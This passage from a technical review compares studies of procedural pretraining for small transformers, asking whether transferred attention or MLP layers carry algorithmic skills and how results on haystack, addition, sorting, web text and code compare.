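| k-Dyck | 87.8 / 59.2 / 60.0 | +27.7 | 98.7 / 71.4 / 72.8 | +37.2 |
| k-Dyck Shuffle | 70.8 / 55.3 / 61.7 | +12.9 | 84.1 / 62.9 / 78.2 | +25.7 |
| Stack | 62.3 / 56.2 / 61.1 | +4.1 | 21.3 / 77.5 / 71.0 | −44.5 |
| Identity | 54.7 / 69.7 / 58.3 | −14.2 | 19.9 / 91.3 / 74.5 | −63.2 |
| Set | 53.4 / 81.1 / 59.6 | −28.2 | 93.5 / 98.1 / 73.5 | +4.6 |
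| Union | 48.6 / 59.8 / 65.0 | −17.1 | 16.9 / 76.4 / 72.3 | −49.1 |
| Reverse | 46.1 / 60.9 / 57.8 | −13.5 | 16.7 / 82.1 / 71.2 | −53.9 |
| Delete | 60.7 / 63.3 / 59.2 | −2.7 | 20.1 / 81.3 / 78.0 | −56.5 |
| Rule 110 | 69.6 / 65.8 / 63.1 | −0.2 | 76.9 / 73.9 / 77.1 | +8.6 |

The k-Dyck and k-Dyck Shuffle rows both use 16 bracket types for addition and eight for sorting. On the sorting task, transferring the entire 8-Dyck model gives one of the best results, 98.7%, but transferring only its attention layers or only its MLP layers leaves the new model more than nine points below the baseline. On the addition task, transferring either part of the 16-Dyck model alone leaves the new model within a point of the baseline, while transferring the entire model puts it almost 29 points above.

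Some of this pattern may reflect how the authors chose the rows. They tried k-Dyck with 4, 8 and 16 bracket types and, for each task, ran the partial transfers only on the version with the best full-transfer score, which pushes up the interaction. The choice hardly matters for the haystack task, where all three versions exceed 93%, but it matters a great deal for addition, where full transfer from 4-Dyck and 8-Dyck gives 52.7% and 53.4%, both below the baseline. Those models may have a quite different interaction from the 16-Dyck model.

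Set pretraining comes closest to supporting a general claim about attention. With only the attention layers transferred from it, the new model reaches 88.9% on the haystack task, 81.1% on addition and 98.1% on sorting, all well above the baseline. Attention layers from Identity pretraining also help on all three tasks, though less on addition. Those from the other sources do little for addition or sorting.

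After pretraining on stack, identity, union, reverse or delete, a model that inherits all the pretrained weights sorts with about 20% accuracy, while a randomly initialized model reaches 82.7% with the same training. Transferring only the attention layers or only the MLP layers does no comparable harm. These pretraining sequences were long enough for a sorting input, so full transfer here probably includes position embeddings trained for tasks such as copying. Those embeddings are as likely to explain the low accuracy as the combination of attention and MLP layers.

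Across the haystack task, both kinds of addition and sorting, attention-only transfer has the highest mean in 13 of the 36 pairs of pretraining source and target task. Full transfer has the highest mean in 11, the random baseline in 11 and MLP-only transfer in one. Many of the margins are too small to trust. Still, Jiang and colleagues describe the attention layers as the most consistent carrier of useful information, and the results support this better when attention-only transfer is compared with MLP-only transfer than when it is compared with full transfer or no pretraining.

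The multiplication experiments don't show whether the skill sits in attention or MLP layers, because they tested only full transfer. They used a larger model, with four layers and width 512. Union pretraining gave the best result, 63.5% compared with 42.7% from a random start, over three runs.

### The spread between runs

The large spreads in haystack scores across ten runs suggest that each run either finds the solution or misses it, so the mean may describe a result that no single run produced. Full transfer from set pretraining gives 18.9 ± 26.6, which is what nine runs at 10.5% and one at 94.6% would produce. For attention-only transfer, nine runs at 97.5% and one at 11.8% would give the reported 88.9 ± 27.1. Other combinations are possible. If runs do either succeed or fail, transferring only the attention layers instead of the full model raises the chance of success from about one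 in ten to about nine in ten. Stack pretraining with full transfer, at 55.2 ± 39.3, appears to succeed about half the time.

The large effects on the haystack task are much larger than this uncertainty. If the runs are independent, the 89-point interaction for 4-Dyck has a standard error of about half a point, and the 76-point interaction for identity has a standard error of about five points. The interactions of 28 points for 16-Dyck in addition and 37 points for 8-Dyck in sorting have standard errors of four to five points. Smaller interactions, such as −2.7 points for delete in addition, could easily be due to chance.

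The ten runs may not be independent, because neither paper makes clear whether each had its own pretraining phase. If all ten runs for a given kind of data started from the same pretrained model, the spread leaves out variation between pretraining runs. Full transfer from 4-Dyck, 8-Dyck and 16-Dyck gives 56.3%, 98.7% and 95.5% on sorting. These differences might come from the number of bracket types or from chance variation between three pretraining runs.

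### Do MLP layers carry reversed addition?

Jiang and colleagues make one exception to their conclusion about attention. In reversed addition, they write, MLP-only and full transfer do better than attention-only transfer. Shinnick and colleagues had likewise concluded that some kinds of pretraining put useful structure in the MLP layers. The comparison with the baseline, which is 76.4 ± 23.2, changes the picture:

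| Pretraining | Full transfer | Attention only | MLP only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-Dyck | 83.5 ± 0.6 | 49.1 ± 20.3 | 64.0 ± 26.4 |
| 8-Dyck Shuffle | 90.1 ± 5.9 | 63.3 ± 18.1 | 65.8 ± 24.8 |
| Stack | 34.9 ± 0.2 | 42.1 ± 8.1 | 74.4 ± 24.7 |
| Identity | 42.7 ± 0.9 | 45.2 ± 3.7 | 71.7 ± 29.2 |
| Set | 44.6 ± 5.1 | 54.4 ± 10.4 | 71.2 ± 23.7 |
| Union | 50.8 ± 0.2 | 50.3 ± 16.5 | 72.3 ± 29.6 |
| Reverse | 46.8 ± 1.3 | 44.6 ± 3.4 | 75.8 ± 27.1 |
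| Delete | 40.0 ± 1.8 | 44.6 ± 9.2 | 55.2 ± 23.0 |
| Rule 110 | 91.1 ± 16.1 | 75.5 ± 27.2 | 70.5 ± 31.6 |

MLP-only transfer beats attention-only transfer in eight of the nine rows, but all nine MLP-only scores are below the baseline. They average 69%, while the attention-only scores average 52%. MLP-only transfer therefore seems to score higher because it harms performance less. It may not even do that harm in every case. With the MLP layers from identity pretraining, the score is 4.7 points below the baseline, with a standard error of about 12, so those layers may have no effect. With the attention layers from the same pretrained model, the score is 31 points below the baseline, with a standard error of about seven.

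For stack, identity, set, union and reverse, full transfer also falls far below the baseline, and transferring the attention layers alone produces most of the drop. One possible reason is that a head trained to search for a matching symbol works poorly when a 20-digit input contains only ten different digits. But digits also repeat in forward addition, where the attention layers from set pretraining help.

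Rule 110 gives the highest score with full transfer, 91.1%, but shows no benefit from transferring only the MLP layers (70.5%) or only the attention layers (75.5%). The full-transfer result is also uncertain, since it is 14.7 points above the baseline with a standard error of about nine. The two bracket rows again have large positive interactions, 47 points for 16-Dyck and 37 for 8-Dyck Shuffle, but with standard errors of 13 and 12.

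Every MLP-only score on the haystack and sorting tasks is below the baseline. In forward addition, seven of the nine MLP-only scores are above the baseline, but the largest gain, 5.9 points, is within the noise. These experiments show no clear case in which pretrained MLP layers alone help a small model learn an algorithmic task.

### Shuffled weights and added noise

Pretraining might help for a simple reason, such as leaving the weights at a better overall size. Wu and colleagues had found that random weights drawn with the same mean and standard deviation as each pretrained weight matrix gave 39% of the benefit of pretraining on text. Shinnick and colleagues tested this explanation by shuffling the pretrained weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement. In a separate test, they added random noise of increasing strength.

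They applied both tests to the pretrained weights that worked best as a starting point for each task. For the haystack task, these were the attention layers from stack pretraining. For the other tasks, they were the complete models pretrained on 16-Dyck for addition, 8-Dyck Shuffle for reversed addition and 8-Dyck for sorting.

| Weights | Haystack | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
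| Pretrained | 98.9 ± 0.8 | 87.8 ± 4.2 | 90.1 ± 5.9 | 98.7 ± 0.3 |
| Shuffled | 17.2 ± 12.7 | 61.0 ± 9.1 | 82.9 ± 23.5 | 94.2 ± 4.2 |
| Noise 0.01 | 98.6 ± 1.7 | 77.6 ± 20.1 | 74.0 ± 21.0 | 96.0 ± 7.6 |
| Noise 0.05 | 50.8 ± 30.5 | 62.1 ± 13.3 | 91.0 ± 15.7 | 71.9 ± 26.1 |
| Noise 0.10 | 32.9 ± 6.1 | 56.4 ± 7.4 | 83.6 ± 21.5 | 37.9 ± 5.8 |
| Baseline | 11.3 ± 0.4 | 59.1 ± 7.0 | 76.4 ± 23.2 | 82.7 ± 11.6 |

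On the haystack and addition tasks, shuffling removes about 93% of the gain over the baseline, so the arrangement of the weights matters. In sorting, the shuffled weights keep 11.5 of the 16 points gained (72%), so much of the benefit may come from the size of the weights, as Shinnick and colleagues partly acknowledge. Nobody shuffled the attention layers from set pretraining before testing them on sorting, so weight size could also explain their 98.1%.

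The noise test is harder to interpret. Both papers conclude that more noise steadily lowers performance, but in reversed addition the score falls to 74.0%, rises to 91.0% and then falls to 83.6% as noise increases. The spreads are too large to show any trend. In sorting, the model with the strongest noise scores 45 points below a random start. If noise only erased useful structure, the score should return to that baseline, so the noise must also do other damage, probably by making the weights too large. GPT-2 draws most of its initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, which is a fifth of the strongest noise if the noise levels are also standard deviations.

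Jiang and colleagues also took the pretraining data that had worked best for each task and shuffled the tokens within each sequence, which breaks the rule that generated them. Models pretrained on the shuffled data scored 10.3% on the haystack task, 52.0% in addition, 65.0% in reversed addition and 69.9% in sorting. All four scores are below the baseline, so a long pretraining phase does not help by itself.

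### Sharp attention heads

Jiang and colleagues looked more closely at which heads matter, using entropy to measure how widely each head spreads its attention:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the attention weight on token i. A head that puts all its weight on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that spreads it evenly over the 61 tokens of a haystack input has an entropy of 4.1. After stack pretraining and training on the haystack task, five of the model's eight heads had an entropy of about 0.8, equivalent to an even spread over about two tokens. The other three were near 3.0, equivalent to about 20 tokens.

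Jiang and colleagues then started new models with only three of the eight pretrained heads. The three sharpest heads did as well as all the pretrained attention layers, and sometimes better, while the three least sharp did about as well as no pretrained attention. At this size, three heads have fewer than 800 weights in total. This result considerably narrows the useful part of the attention layers and fits the induction recipe, which needs only two heads. It would have helped to know which layers the sharp heads were in, since the recipe requires one head in each layer.

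Jiang and colleagues identified the sharp heads after the second phase of training, when they already knew which heads had become selective on the target task. The experiment shows that the heads that end up sharp are the ones worth transferring, but it does not provide a way to identify them beforehand.

Sharp attention alone does not produce the benefit. Jiang and colleagues trained models without pretraining, using a penalty that pushed three heads towards an entropy of 0.8, and these did much worse on the haystack task than models with heads from stack pretraining. They conclude that low entropy is a side effect of what the heads have learned. This is reasonable because entropy measures how concentrated attention is, not where it goes. A head that always attends to the first token would satisfy the penalty. The penalty could also make learning harder by concentrating attention before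 the heads have learned which token to attend to.

### A model assembled from two others

If skills sit in separate components, researchers should be able to combine components from different models. Shinnick and colleagues combined attention layers from set pretraining with MLP layers from Rule 110 pretraining, then trained the assembled model on each task.

| Task | Baseline | Set attention only | Rule 110 MLPs only | Set attention + Rule 110 MLPs |
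|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haystack | 11.3 | 88.9 | 8.7 | 94.4 |
| Addition | 59.1 | 81.1 | 63.1 | 80.3 |
| Reversed addition | 76.4 | 54.4 | 70.5 | 82.9 |
| Sorting | 82.7 | 98.1 | 77.1 | 99.4 |
| Average | 57.4 | 80.6 | 54.9 | 89.3 |

The assembled model does well on all four tasks, so trained MLP layers from a different source clearly do not ruin the attention layers. On three of the tasks, it scores close to the model that inherited only the set attention. The exception is reversed addition, where adding the MLP layers raises the score from 54.4% to 82.9%. That is 6.5 points above the baseline, with a standard error of about nine, so the MLP layers mostly undo the harm done by the attention layers.

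The effects on reversed addition are not additive, although Jiang and colleagues describe the effects of different procedural data that way. Compared with the baseline, the set attention lowers the score by 22.0 points and the Rule 110 MLP layers lower it by 5.9. Adding these effects predicts a score of 48.5%, but the actual score is 34 points higher. The two components evidently affect each other, even though they come from models that never trained together. Testing a version with shuffled Rule 110 weights would show whether this depends on anything the MLP layers learned or only on the size of their weights.

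Assembly is also not necessary for good results on all four tasks. Both papers compare the assembled model only with models pretrained on set or Rule 110, each of which falls below the baseline on at least one task. The complete 16-Dyck model scores 96.9% on the haystack task, 87.8% in addition, 83.5% in reversed addition and 95.5% in sorting. Its average of 90.9% is slightly above that of the assembled model, and it uses only one kind of pretraining. In tests that transferred only the attention layers or only the MLP layers, the benefit of that pretraining disappeared.

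## Transferring parts of a model to language, code and mathematics

In the two-layer models, pretrained MLP layers gave no clear benefit when transferred alone. But when Jiang and colleagues repeated their partial transfers with a 12-layer model and real text, the MLP layers were the best part to keep for English web pages. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite. In the models in that study, attention mattered most on both web text and code, and pretrained MLP layers hurt performance on web text.

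Both studies evaluate transfer mainly with perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to an even guess among 20 tokens, and lower is better. Anything that helps a model predict text lowers perplexity, including knowledge of vocabulary, grammar and facts, so an improvement in perplexity doesn't indicate a particular algorithmic skill the way a higher haystack score does.

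### Five corpora and one model size

Jiang and colleagues use a model the size of GPT-2 small, with 12 heads per layer, a residual stream of width 768 and 124 million parameters. They pretrain it on a procedural task such as set, sort or union for only 100 to 2,500 steps, compared with up to a million for the two-layer models, and then train it on a corpus. They always give it new random token embeddings before the corpus training. This removes one complication of the small-task experiments, where full transfer began with identical embeddings for all symbols.

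| Corpus | Content | Training tokens | Result of partial transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText | Wikipedia articles | 15 million | MLP only beats attention only |
| C4 | Web pages | 655 million | MLP only is best |
| JavaCorpus | Java code without documentation | 105 million | Attention only is best |
| CodeParrot | Code with comments | 1 billion | Full transfer is best |
| DeepMind-Mathematics | Mathematics questions in words and symbols | 1.6 billion | Full transfer is best |

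On C4, a model with full transfer needed 55% of the text to match the final perplexity of a model without procedural pretraining. With only the MLP layers transferred, it needed 42%, or about 275 million tokens instead of 655 million. MLP-only transfer also gave the best accuracy on BLiMP, a grammar test that checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a correct sentence than to a slightly altered, incorrect one. On WikiText, transferring only the MLP layers worked better than transferring only the attention layers, but Jiang and colleagues later name full transfer as their best setting for that corpus.

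On JavaCorpus, transferring only the attention layers gave the lowest perplexity and the highest code-completion accuracy. Jiang and colleagues conclude that attention layers help with structured material and MLP layers with natural language, and that documented code and informal mathematics benefit from both kinds of layer because they mix structure with natural language. They find it puzzling that MLP layers help with natural language, because lists of meaningless symbols contain no facts about the world for those layers to store.

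This explanation fits all five corpora, but the experiments also differed in learning rate. Jiang and colleagues set the learning rate of the procedural phase to that of the corpus that followed, which was 0.0005 for WikiText, C4 and CodeParrot and 0.00008 for JavaCorpus and DeepMind-Mathematics. Their optimiser, AdamW, moves each weight by very roughly the learning rate at each step, so the weights transferred to the Java models had moved about a sixth as far per step as those transferred to the C4 models. The Java and C4 models therefore started from different pretrained layers, and nobody has checked whether transferring attention would still work best on Java after pretraining at the higher rate. C4 and CodeParrot are easier to compare because they share a learning rate.

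Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, also differed. It was 0.1 in the training before WikiText and C4 and 0.01 in the training before the other three. Jiang and colleagues did check the effect of this difference by repeating the C4 experiment with 0.01, and MLP-only transfer still worked best. But the change was very unlikely to affect the result, because at a learning rate of 0.0005, a decay of 0.1 shrinks a weight by only about 12% over 2,500 steps, and less in a shorter run.

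The pretrained MLP weights may help simply because their overall size is better for learning text. Jiang and colleagues did not test this by repeating their weight-shuffling control on the 12-layer model before training it on C4. Without that test, the 42% figure shows that the pretrained MLP layers are a good starting point for text, but not that they contain a procedure.

All of these component tests used the 124-million-parameter model. Jiang and colleagues also trained models with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters after union pretraining, but only with full transfer. The larger one reached a perplexity of 27.3 on C4, compared with 28.8 without procedural pretraining, and needed only 66% of the text to match the model without it. Full transfer therefore still helps in a model ten times larger, but it is unknown whether MLP-only transfer would still beat it at that size.

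### Pretraining on cellular automata

Lee and colleagues use larger models and very different synthetic data. Their cellular automata apply the same local rule to every cell, as Rule 110 does, but on a grid of 12 by 12 cells, each with ten possible states. A small neural network with random weights computes each cell's next state from the three-by-three block around it. The weights stay fixed within a sequence and change between sequences. Each token stands for a two-by-two patch, and the transformer learns to predict the next patch from the grids so far.

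The rule in this task changes between examples, so the model has to infer it from earlier grids, much as it has to find the answer to the haystack task in its input. In set and sort, the rule is always the same, so a model can store it in its weights.

Most of the experiments use a Llama-type model with 1.6 billion parameters, pretrained on 164 million tokens of automata. Lee and colleagues then replace the embedding and output matrices and train the whole model on a corpus. On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, average perplexity over four runs was 14.66 when training started from random weights and 13.82 after the automata pretraining. The pretraining also lowered perplexity from 1.92 to 1.84 on CodeParrot and from 8.11 to 7.70 on OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. The same amount of pretraining on C4 text gave 14.69 on OpenWebText, no better than starting from random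 weights.

To find out which layers account for the benefit, Lee and colleagues reset selected parts of the pretrained model to random values before training on text, with at least two runs per variant. Resetting the attention layers raised perplexity the most on both OpenWebText and CodeParrot. Keeping the pretrained MLP layers and layer normalisation, rather than resetting them, made the model worse on OpenWebText and made almost no difference on CodeParrot. Lee and colleagues did not report a component test on OpenWebMath, so the evidence on mathematics comes from DeepMind-Mathematics alone.

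Lee and colleagues infer that attention layers learn general ways of tracking dependencies, while MLP layers learn patterns specific to the automata. They looked for one such general mechanism, the prefix matching that induction heads perform. They fed each model a random sequence twice in a row and measured how much each head attended from a token's second occurrence to the token that had followed its first. They then subtracted the attention the head gave to the same position when the second half was a different random sequence. Models pretrained on automata had 22 times as many heads with a difference above a threshold as models with random weights.

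That ratio depends on the threshold, which Lee and colleagues set at the 99th percentile of heads in random models, so about 1% of random heads pass, or roughly eight of the 768 heads in a model. Twenty-two times as many is about 170 heads, more than a fifth of the total. But a head with random weights is unlikely to favour the right token, so the threshold may be low, and some of the 170 may match prefixes only weakly. The test also measures only where a head attends, not what it copies.

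These heads are in place before the model has trained on any text, so they are a plausible source of the benefit. Lee and colleagues did not test whether removing them, or transferring them alone, would change perplexity. The experiment with the three sharpest heads of a stack-pretrained model tested the role of specific heads more directly, but on a far smaller model and an artificial task.

Two controls at 400 million parameters ruled out simple explanations for the benefit of pretraining on automata. A model without pretraining reached a perplexity of 17.83 on OpenWebText, and a model pretrained on automata reached 16.32. Random weights that matched only the basic statistics of the pretrained weights gave 17.77, which is 4% of that improvement. Mimetic initialisation, a formula that gives attention matrices the diagonal patterns common in trained transformers, gave 17.81. Pretraining on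 automata therefore gives these models something more specific than good weight sizes or a generic attention pattern. Both controls were applied to the whole model, so they do not show whether the same holds for each layer type separately.

### Why the two studies disagree about web text

Jiang and colleagues keep one component and reset the rest, while Lee and colleagues reset one and keep the rest. These designs can easily lead to different conclusions when a component works only in combination with others. In the haystack test after 4-Dyck pretraining, for example, keeping either layer type alone appeared to give no benefit, but resetting either one would probably have appeared to do severe damage.

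Attention and MLP layers are the only two large kinds of layer in a transformer, and both studies discard the token embeddings, so resetting attention is almost the same as keeping only the MLP layers. Jiang and colleagues got their best result this way on C4, while Lee and colleagues got their worst on OpenWebText. The remaining differences in design are small. A model whose attention has been reset still has its pretrained layer normalisation, and Jiang and colleagues do not state whether their model keeps it too. GPT-2 also learns its position embeddings, whereas Llama-type models encode position by a fixed rotation of queries and keys, which leaves nothing to transfer.

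Layer normalisation could matter more than its few parameters suggest. If the automata left it with unsuitable scales, a model that kept them alongside fresh attention layers might do badly even with useful MLP layers. Otherwise the explanation must lie in the other differences between the studies:

| | Jiang and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Set, sort or union, with one fixed rule | Automata, with a new rule in each sequence |
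| Synthetic tokens | Up to about 20 million | 164 million |
| Model | 124 million parameters, GPT-2 type | Mostly 1.6 billion parameters, Llama type |
| Web text | C4, 655 million tokens | OpenWebText, 9 billion tokens |

The amount of web text is an unlikely cause, because both studies used between five and six tokens per parameter. The choice of corpus also seems to be a minor factor, because C4 and OpenWebText are both broad collections of English web pages.

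The synthetic data are a more likely explanation. Training on automata rewards a model for finding regularities in its context, which is done by attention, and may leave the MLP layers full of details about grids. Jiang and colleagues tested the effect of the data only within their own family of tasks. MLP-only transfer beat full transfer on C4 after pretraining on each of set, sort and union, so the result doesn't depend on one task, but all three are short exercises with a fixed rule. Lee and colleagues varied the complexity of their automata and found that web text benefits from more complex ones than code does. They used full transfer for that comparison, so it doesn't show which layers were responsible.

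The length of the synthetic phase may matter too. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, pretrained a model on formal languages for 500 to 4,000 steps and found that for every language that helped, the benefit on C4 first grew and then shrank. Jiang and colleagues found something similar for set and union: transfer to C4 worked best at an intermediate loss on the procedural task. Perhaps the MLP layers help early in the synthetic phase and become too specialised later, while the attention layers stay useful. This would explain both the benefit after a few million tokens and the harm after 164 million. But both papers' results on training length are for full transfer, and nobody has repeated the component test at different points in the synthetic phase.

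Model size and architecture have not been tested as causes either. Of the possible explanations, only weight decay, the choice among three similar tasks and the switch from web text to code have been checked directly with a component test. Pretraining the same model separately on union and on automata, then transferring every combination of attention, MLP layers and layer normalisation to the same corpus, would show how much the data alone explain.

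The two studies agree more closely on code. On CodeParrot, the only corpus on which both ran a component test, both found that the pretrained attention layers were worth keeping. Jiang and colleagues found that full transfer beat attention-only transfer, so the pretrained MLP layers added something, whereas Lee and colleagues found that the MLP layers added almost nothing.

### Pruning attention heads after Shuffle Dyck

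Hu and colleagues asked whether a model still relies on the attention heads it trained on brackets after it has learned English. They trained Pythia 160M, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, first on Shuffle Dyck with 64 bracket types for 500 steps and then on 665 million tokens of C4.

Between the two phases, Hu and colleagues looked for the attention heads that mattered for brackets. They used a pruning algorithm to choose which half of the heads to keep, with the loss on Shuffle Dyck as low as possible. All heads still took part in the training on C4. After that training, they switched off the half that the algorithm had not kept, by replacing each head's output with its average. For comparison, they also switched off random halves and, separately, the half that the algorithm had kept.

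The model predicted text and judged grammar much better with only the bracket heads than with a random half of its heads, and it did worst without the bracket heads. The difference from random halves was far too large to be chance, so the bracket heads had become more important than average for English. They were not enough by themselves, since the full model did better.

This ablation evidence shows that the trained model depends on those heads, but not that they contain everything useful from the bracket phase. The model may depend on them only because earlier training gave them a lead over the other heads, regardless of what they learned. Repeating the procedure after pretraining on a language that does not help would test this. One such language is *ww*, in which a string is followed by its exact copy. Pretraining on it made the model of Hu and colleagues worse at C4 for every duration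 they tried.

The exception is morphology, the forms that words take, which accounts for 27% of the BLiMP examples. With only the bracket half of the heads active, accuracy fell much more on morphology than on syntax and meaning. This suggests that the heads most important for word forms are in the other half. One might expect this, because brackets have structure but no word forms. Yet the full model was better at morphology with bracket pretraining than without it.

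The bracket phase therefore also improved a skill that depends heavily on other heads, which Hu and colleagues call a second-order effect. Because the bracket heads already handled some of the structure, the remaining heads might have had more capacity to learn word forms. The MLP layers might equally account for part of the benefit, but the experiment cannot show whether they do because it pruned only attention heads. Since it does not compare the two layer types, it does not support either side in the disagreement over web text.

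### Stacks, queues and questions in several steps

Perplexity may also be too coarse a measure for locating skills. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) pretrained small language models on the stack task, trained them on educational web pages and then fine-tuned them on questions that take several steps to answer. A typical question is where the director of a particular film was born, which requires first identifying the director. The stack phase added only about 1% to the training tokens.

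| Benchmark | Text only | Stack, then text |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 38.10 | 41.99 |
| HotpotQA | 41.34 | 43.54 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 50.37 | 51.24 |

These are F1 scores for a model with 135 million parameters. F1 measures how much the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the correct answer. The gains appeared mainly on questions where each step uses the previous answer. Questions that compare or combine separate facts showed no consistent gain. Scores rose even though the loss on text was about the same with and without the stack phase. In a model with 360 million parameters, the loss was slightly worse with the stack phase, but MuSiQue and HotpotQA scores still rose.

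A small change to the synthetic task removed the benefit. Shinnick and colleagues kept the same input sequences but replaced the stack with a queue, in which each pop removes the oldest item instead of the newest. Models pretrained on the queue did worse on the benchmarks than models with no synthetic phase at all, although their loss on text was again similar.

The stack and queue tasks look alike but require different computations. After the operations push A, push B, pop, push C, a stack holds A and C, while a queue holds B and C. Moving the pop to right after push A changes the stack's final contents to B and C but leaves the queue's unchanged. A queue always ends with the most recent items, so a model can find them by counting pushes and pops. For a stack, the model must work out which item each pop removed, which is the same problem as matching nested brackets. This could be why only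 the stack task helps with chains of dependent steps, although Shinnick and colleagues do not establish this.

Another variant fits this reading. It kept the rules of the stack but listed the final contents in random order, so the model still had to work out which items were left. This variant preserved much of the benefit, scoring close to the original on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA and a little lower on MuSiQue.

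Shinnick and colleagues transferred the whole model, including the embeddings, and they leave open how the stack phase changes the weights. The task itself doesn't show which layers hold the skill either, because the known two-layer solution for nested brackets uses both attention and MLP layers. When the stack phase came after the text instead of before it, the best MuSiQue score was 37.93, no better than with text alone. This hints that stack training helps indirectly, by changing what the model goes on to learn from text, because a finished procedure stored in some layer should also help when it is added late.

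Perplexity could miss layers that matter in the component tests, because attention layers that don't improve perplexity on C4 might still improve answers to chained questions. Jiang and colleagues also tested their partial transfers on grammar and code completion, but neither requires several dependent steps.

### Logical derivations and images

Two further studies transferred procedural training to new settings, and each found changes in both attention and MLP layers. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, pretrained a model with 254 million parameters on step-by-step logical derivations and then on about 100 billion tokens of text. The component tests on text all used far fewer tokens. With one run per condition, the model averaged 87.4% on 17 simple language tasks, compared with 77.3% without the logic phase.

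Cheng and colleagues always transferred all attention and MLP layers together, so they have no test of which type carried the benefit. They did follow the stable rank of the weight matrices, which shows how many directions a matrix really uses:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

Here σ₁ is the largest singular value, which is the most the matrix stretches any direction, and the other singular values follow in decreasing order. A matrix that stretches ten directions equally and sends the rest to zero has a stable rank of 10, while one dominated by a single direction has a stable rank near 1. During the logic phase, the stable rank kept falling in both attention and MLP layers. With brackets or with set, sort and union data, it dropped at the start and then levelled off. Logic therefore changes both layer types more than the other data do, but a large change in a layer doesn't prove that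 the change is useful for text.

The same study is a reason to be cautious about the C4 results. After 100 billion tokens of text, pretraining on set, sort and union had lowered perplexity only from 11.18 to 11.09, and the average on the language tasks was 76.8%, slightly below that of the model without this pretraining. Cheng and colleagues used about 2.5 billion synthetic tokens, over a hundred times as many as Jiang and colleagues, which may have been too many. It is also possible that the text savings measured at 655 million tokens are mostly an early advantage that shrinks with longer training.

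Vision transformers treat small patches of an image as tokens. In *Can You Learn to See Without Images?*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) first trained them to fill in missing brackets in 64-Dyck strings, with the embeddings frozen so that the models had to learn in their attention and MLP layers. After ordinary training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, accuracy was 79.21%, compared with 77.49% for models that started from random weights.

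Shinnick and colleagues report that both layer types contributed to the improvement, which came mainly from the network's later layers. Lee and colleagues cite this study to support their view that attention carries most of the transferable structure, but it fits better with the mixed results on documented code and mathematics. Mimetic initialisation, which sets only the attention weights, reached 78.68% on ImageNet, recovering about 70% of the gain from bracket pretraining. In the text models of Lee and colleagues, the same kind of formula recovered only about 1% of the gain from automata. A good starting pattern for attention therefore seems to help much more in some settings than in others, so the share of the benefit that sits in attention may differ between images and text.

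## Training with attention or MLP weights frozen or swapped

Partial transfer starts a layer from trained weights, while a freezing experiment leaves the layer untrained. Dong and colleagues ran freezing experiments on tasks ranging from in-context recall to ordinary text. Their results separate two easily confused properties of attention, having weights that respond to the input and having weights shaped by training.

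### What stays trainable

The experiments compare a standard Llama-type model with three variants:

| Model | Fixed at random values | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | nothing | everything |
| Frozen-MLP | MLP matrices | embeddings, all attention matrices |
| Frozen-QK | query and key matrices | embeddings, value and output matrices, MLP layers |
| MixiT | the attention pattern | embeddings, value and output matrices, MLP layers |

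A frozen-QK head still compares queries with keys, so its attention weights change with the input, although the rule for comparing them is random. MixiT, short for "Mixing Transformer", removes this dependence. Each head has a table of weights that stays the same for every input:

pattern = I + W − W̄

Here the term I passes on each position's own vector, W holds random numbers drawn before training, and W̄ holds the column averages of W. Subtracting W̄ makes the weights for each position add up to one, though unlike softmax weights, they can be negative.

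MixiT also differs from the other models in its position embeddings, which Dong and colleagues made learned because it has no queries and keys to rotate. They searched for good settings (such as depth, width and number of heads) separately for each task. The scores therefore show how well each design can do within a range of sizes, and don't quite isolate the effect of a single change to one model.

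| Task | Standard | Frozen-MLP | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haystack, up to 30 pairs | 100% | 100% | 97.01% | 11.24% |
| k-hop recall | 99.99% | 99.89% | 96.73% | 48.58% |
| One-type brackets | 95.80% | – | 97.38% | 96.17% |
| Ten-digit addition | 98.58% | – | 100% | 100% |
| Addition modulo 599 | 100% | – | 100% | 100% |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 90.55% | – | 90.86% | 92.56% |

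Dong and colleagues give no frozen-MLP scores for brackets, addition or sentiment, so their experiments do not test whether those tasks need trained MLP layers.

### Recall needs attention that responds to the input

MixiT scores 11.24% on the haystack task, which is no better than guessing a random value from the context. With m pairs in the context, such a guess is right 1/m of the time. The number of pairs varies evenly from 1 to 30, so guessing has an average accuracy of (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/30)/30, or 13.3%. MixiT has at best learned that the answer is one of the values in the input.

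The frozen-QK model scored 97.01% even though its query and key matrices were never trained, because changes in the residual stream are enough for it to form induction heads. However, its accuracy fell sooner than that of the standard and frozen-MLP models as the number of pairs grew.

The k-hop task chains several lookups. In the string adcada, the last a points to the d that followed the previous a, and that d points to the c that followed the previous d. The 2-hop answer is therefore c. With five layers and up to 16 hops, all three models whose attention responds to the input scored above 96%. MixiT scored 48.58%, which is harder to interpret than its haystack score because guessing does fairly well when only a few symbols are possible, as in this example.

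The three models rank in the same order on language modelling. On Wikipedia text, the reported losses correspond to perplexities of about 16 for the standard model, 22 for frozen-QK and 42 for MixiT. On educational web pages, they are about 21, 24 and 59. Ordinary text often repeats names and phrases from earlier in the passage, so a model that can't recall them should predict the text less well, though other factors may also contribute to the gap.

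### Brackets and addition with a random attention pattern

MixiT does about as well as the standard model on one-type brackets, but this result is hard to interpret because Dong and colleagues do not state how many of the test strings were balanced. They write that they sampled strings of length 40 at random. If each bracket were equally likely to be opening or closing, only 0.6% of such strings would be balanced, and a model that always answered "unbalanced" would score 99.4%, higher than any model in the table.

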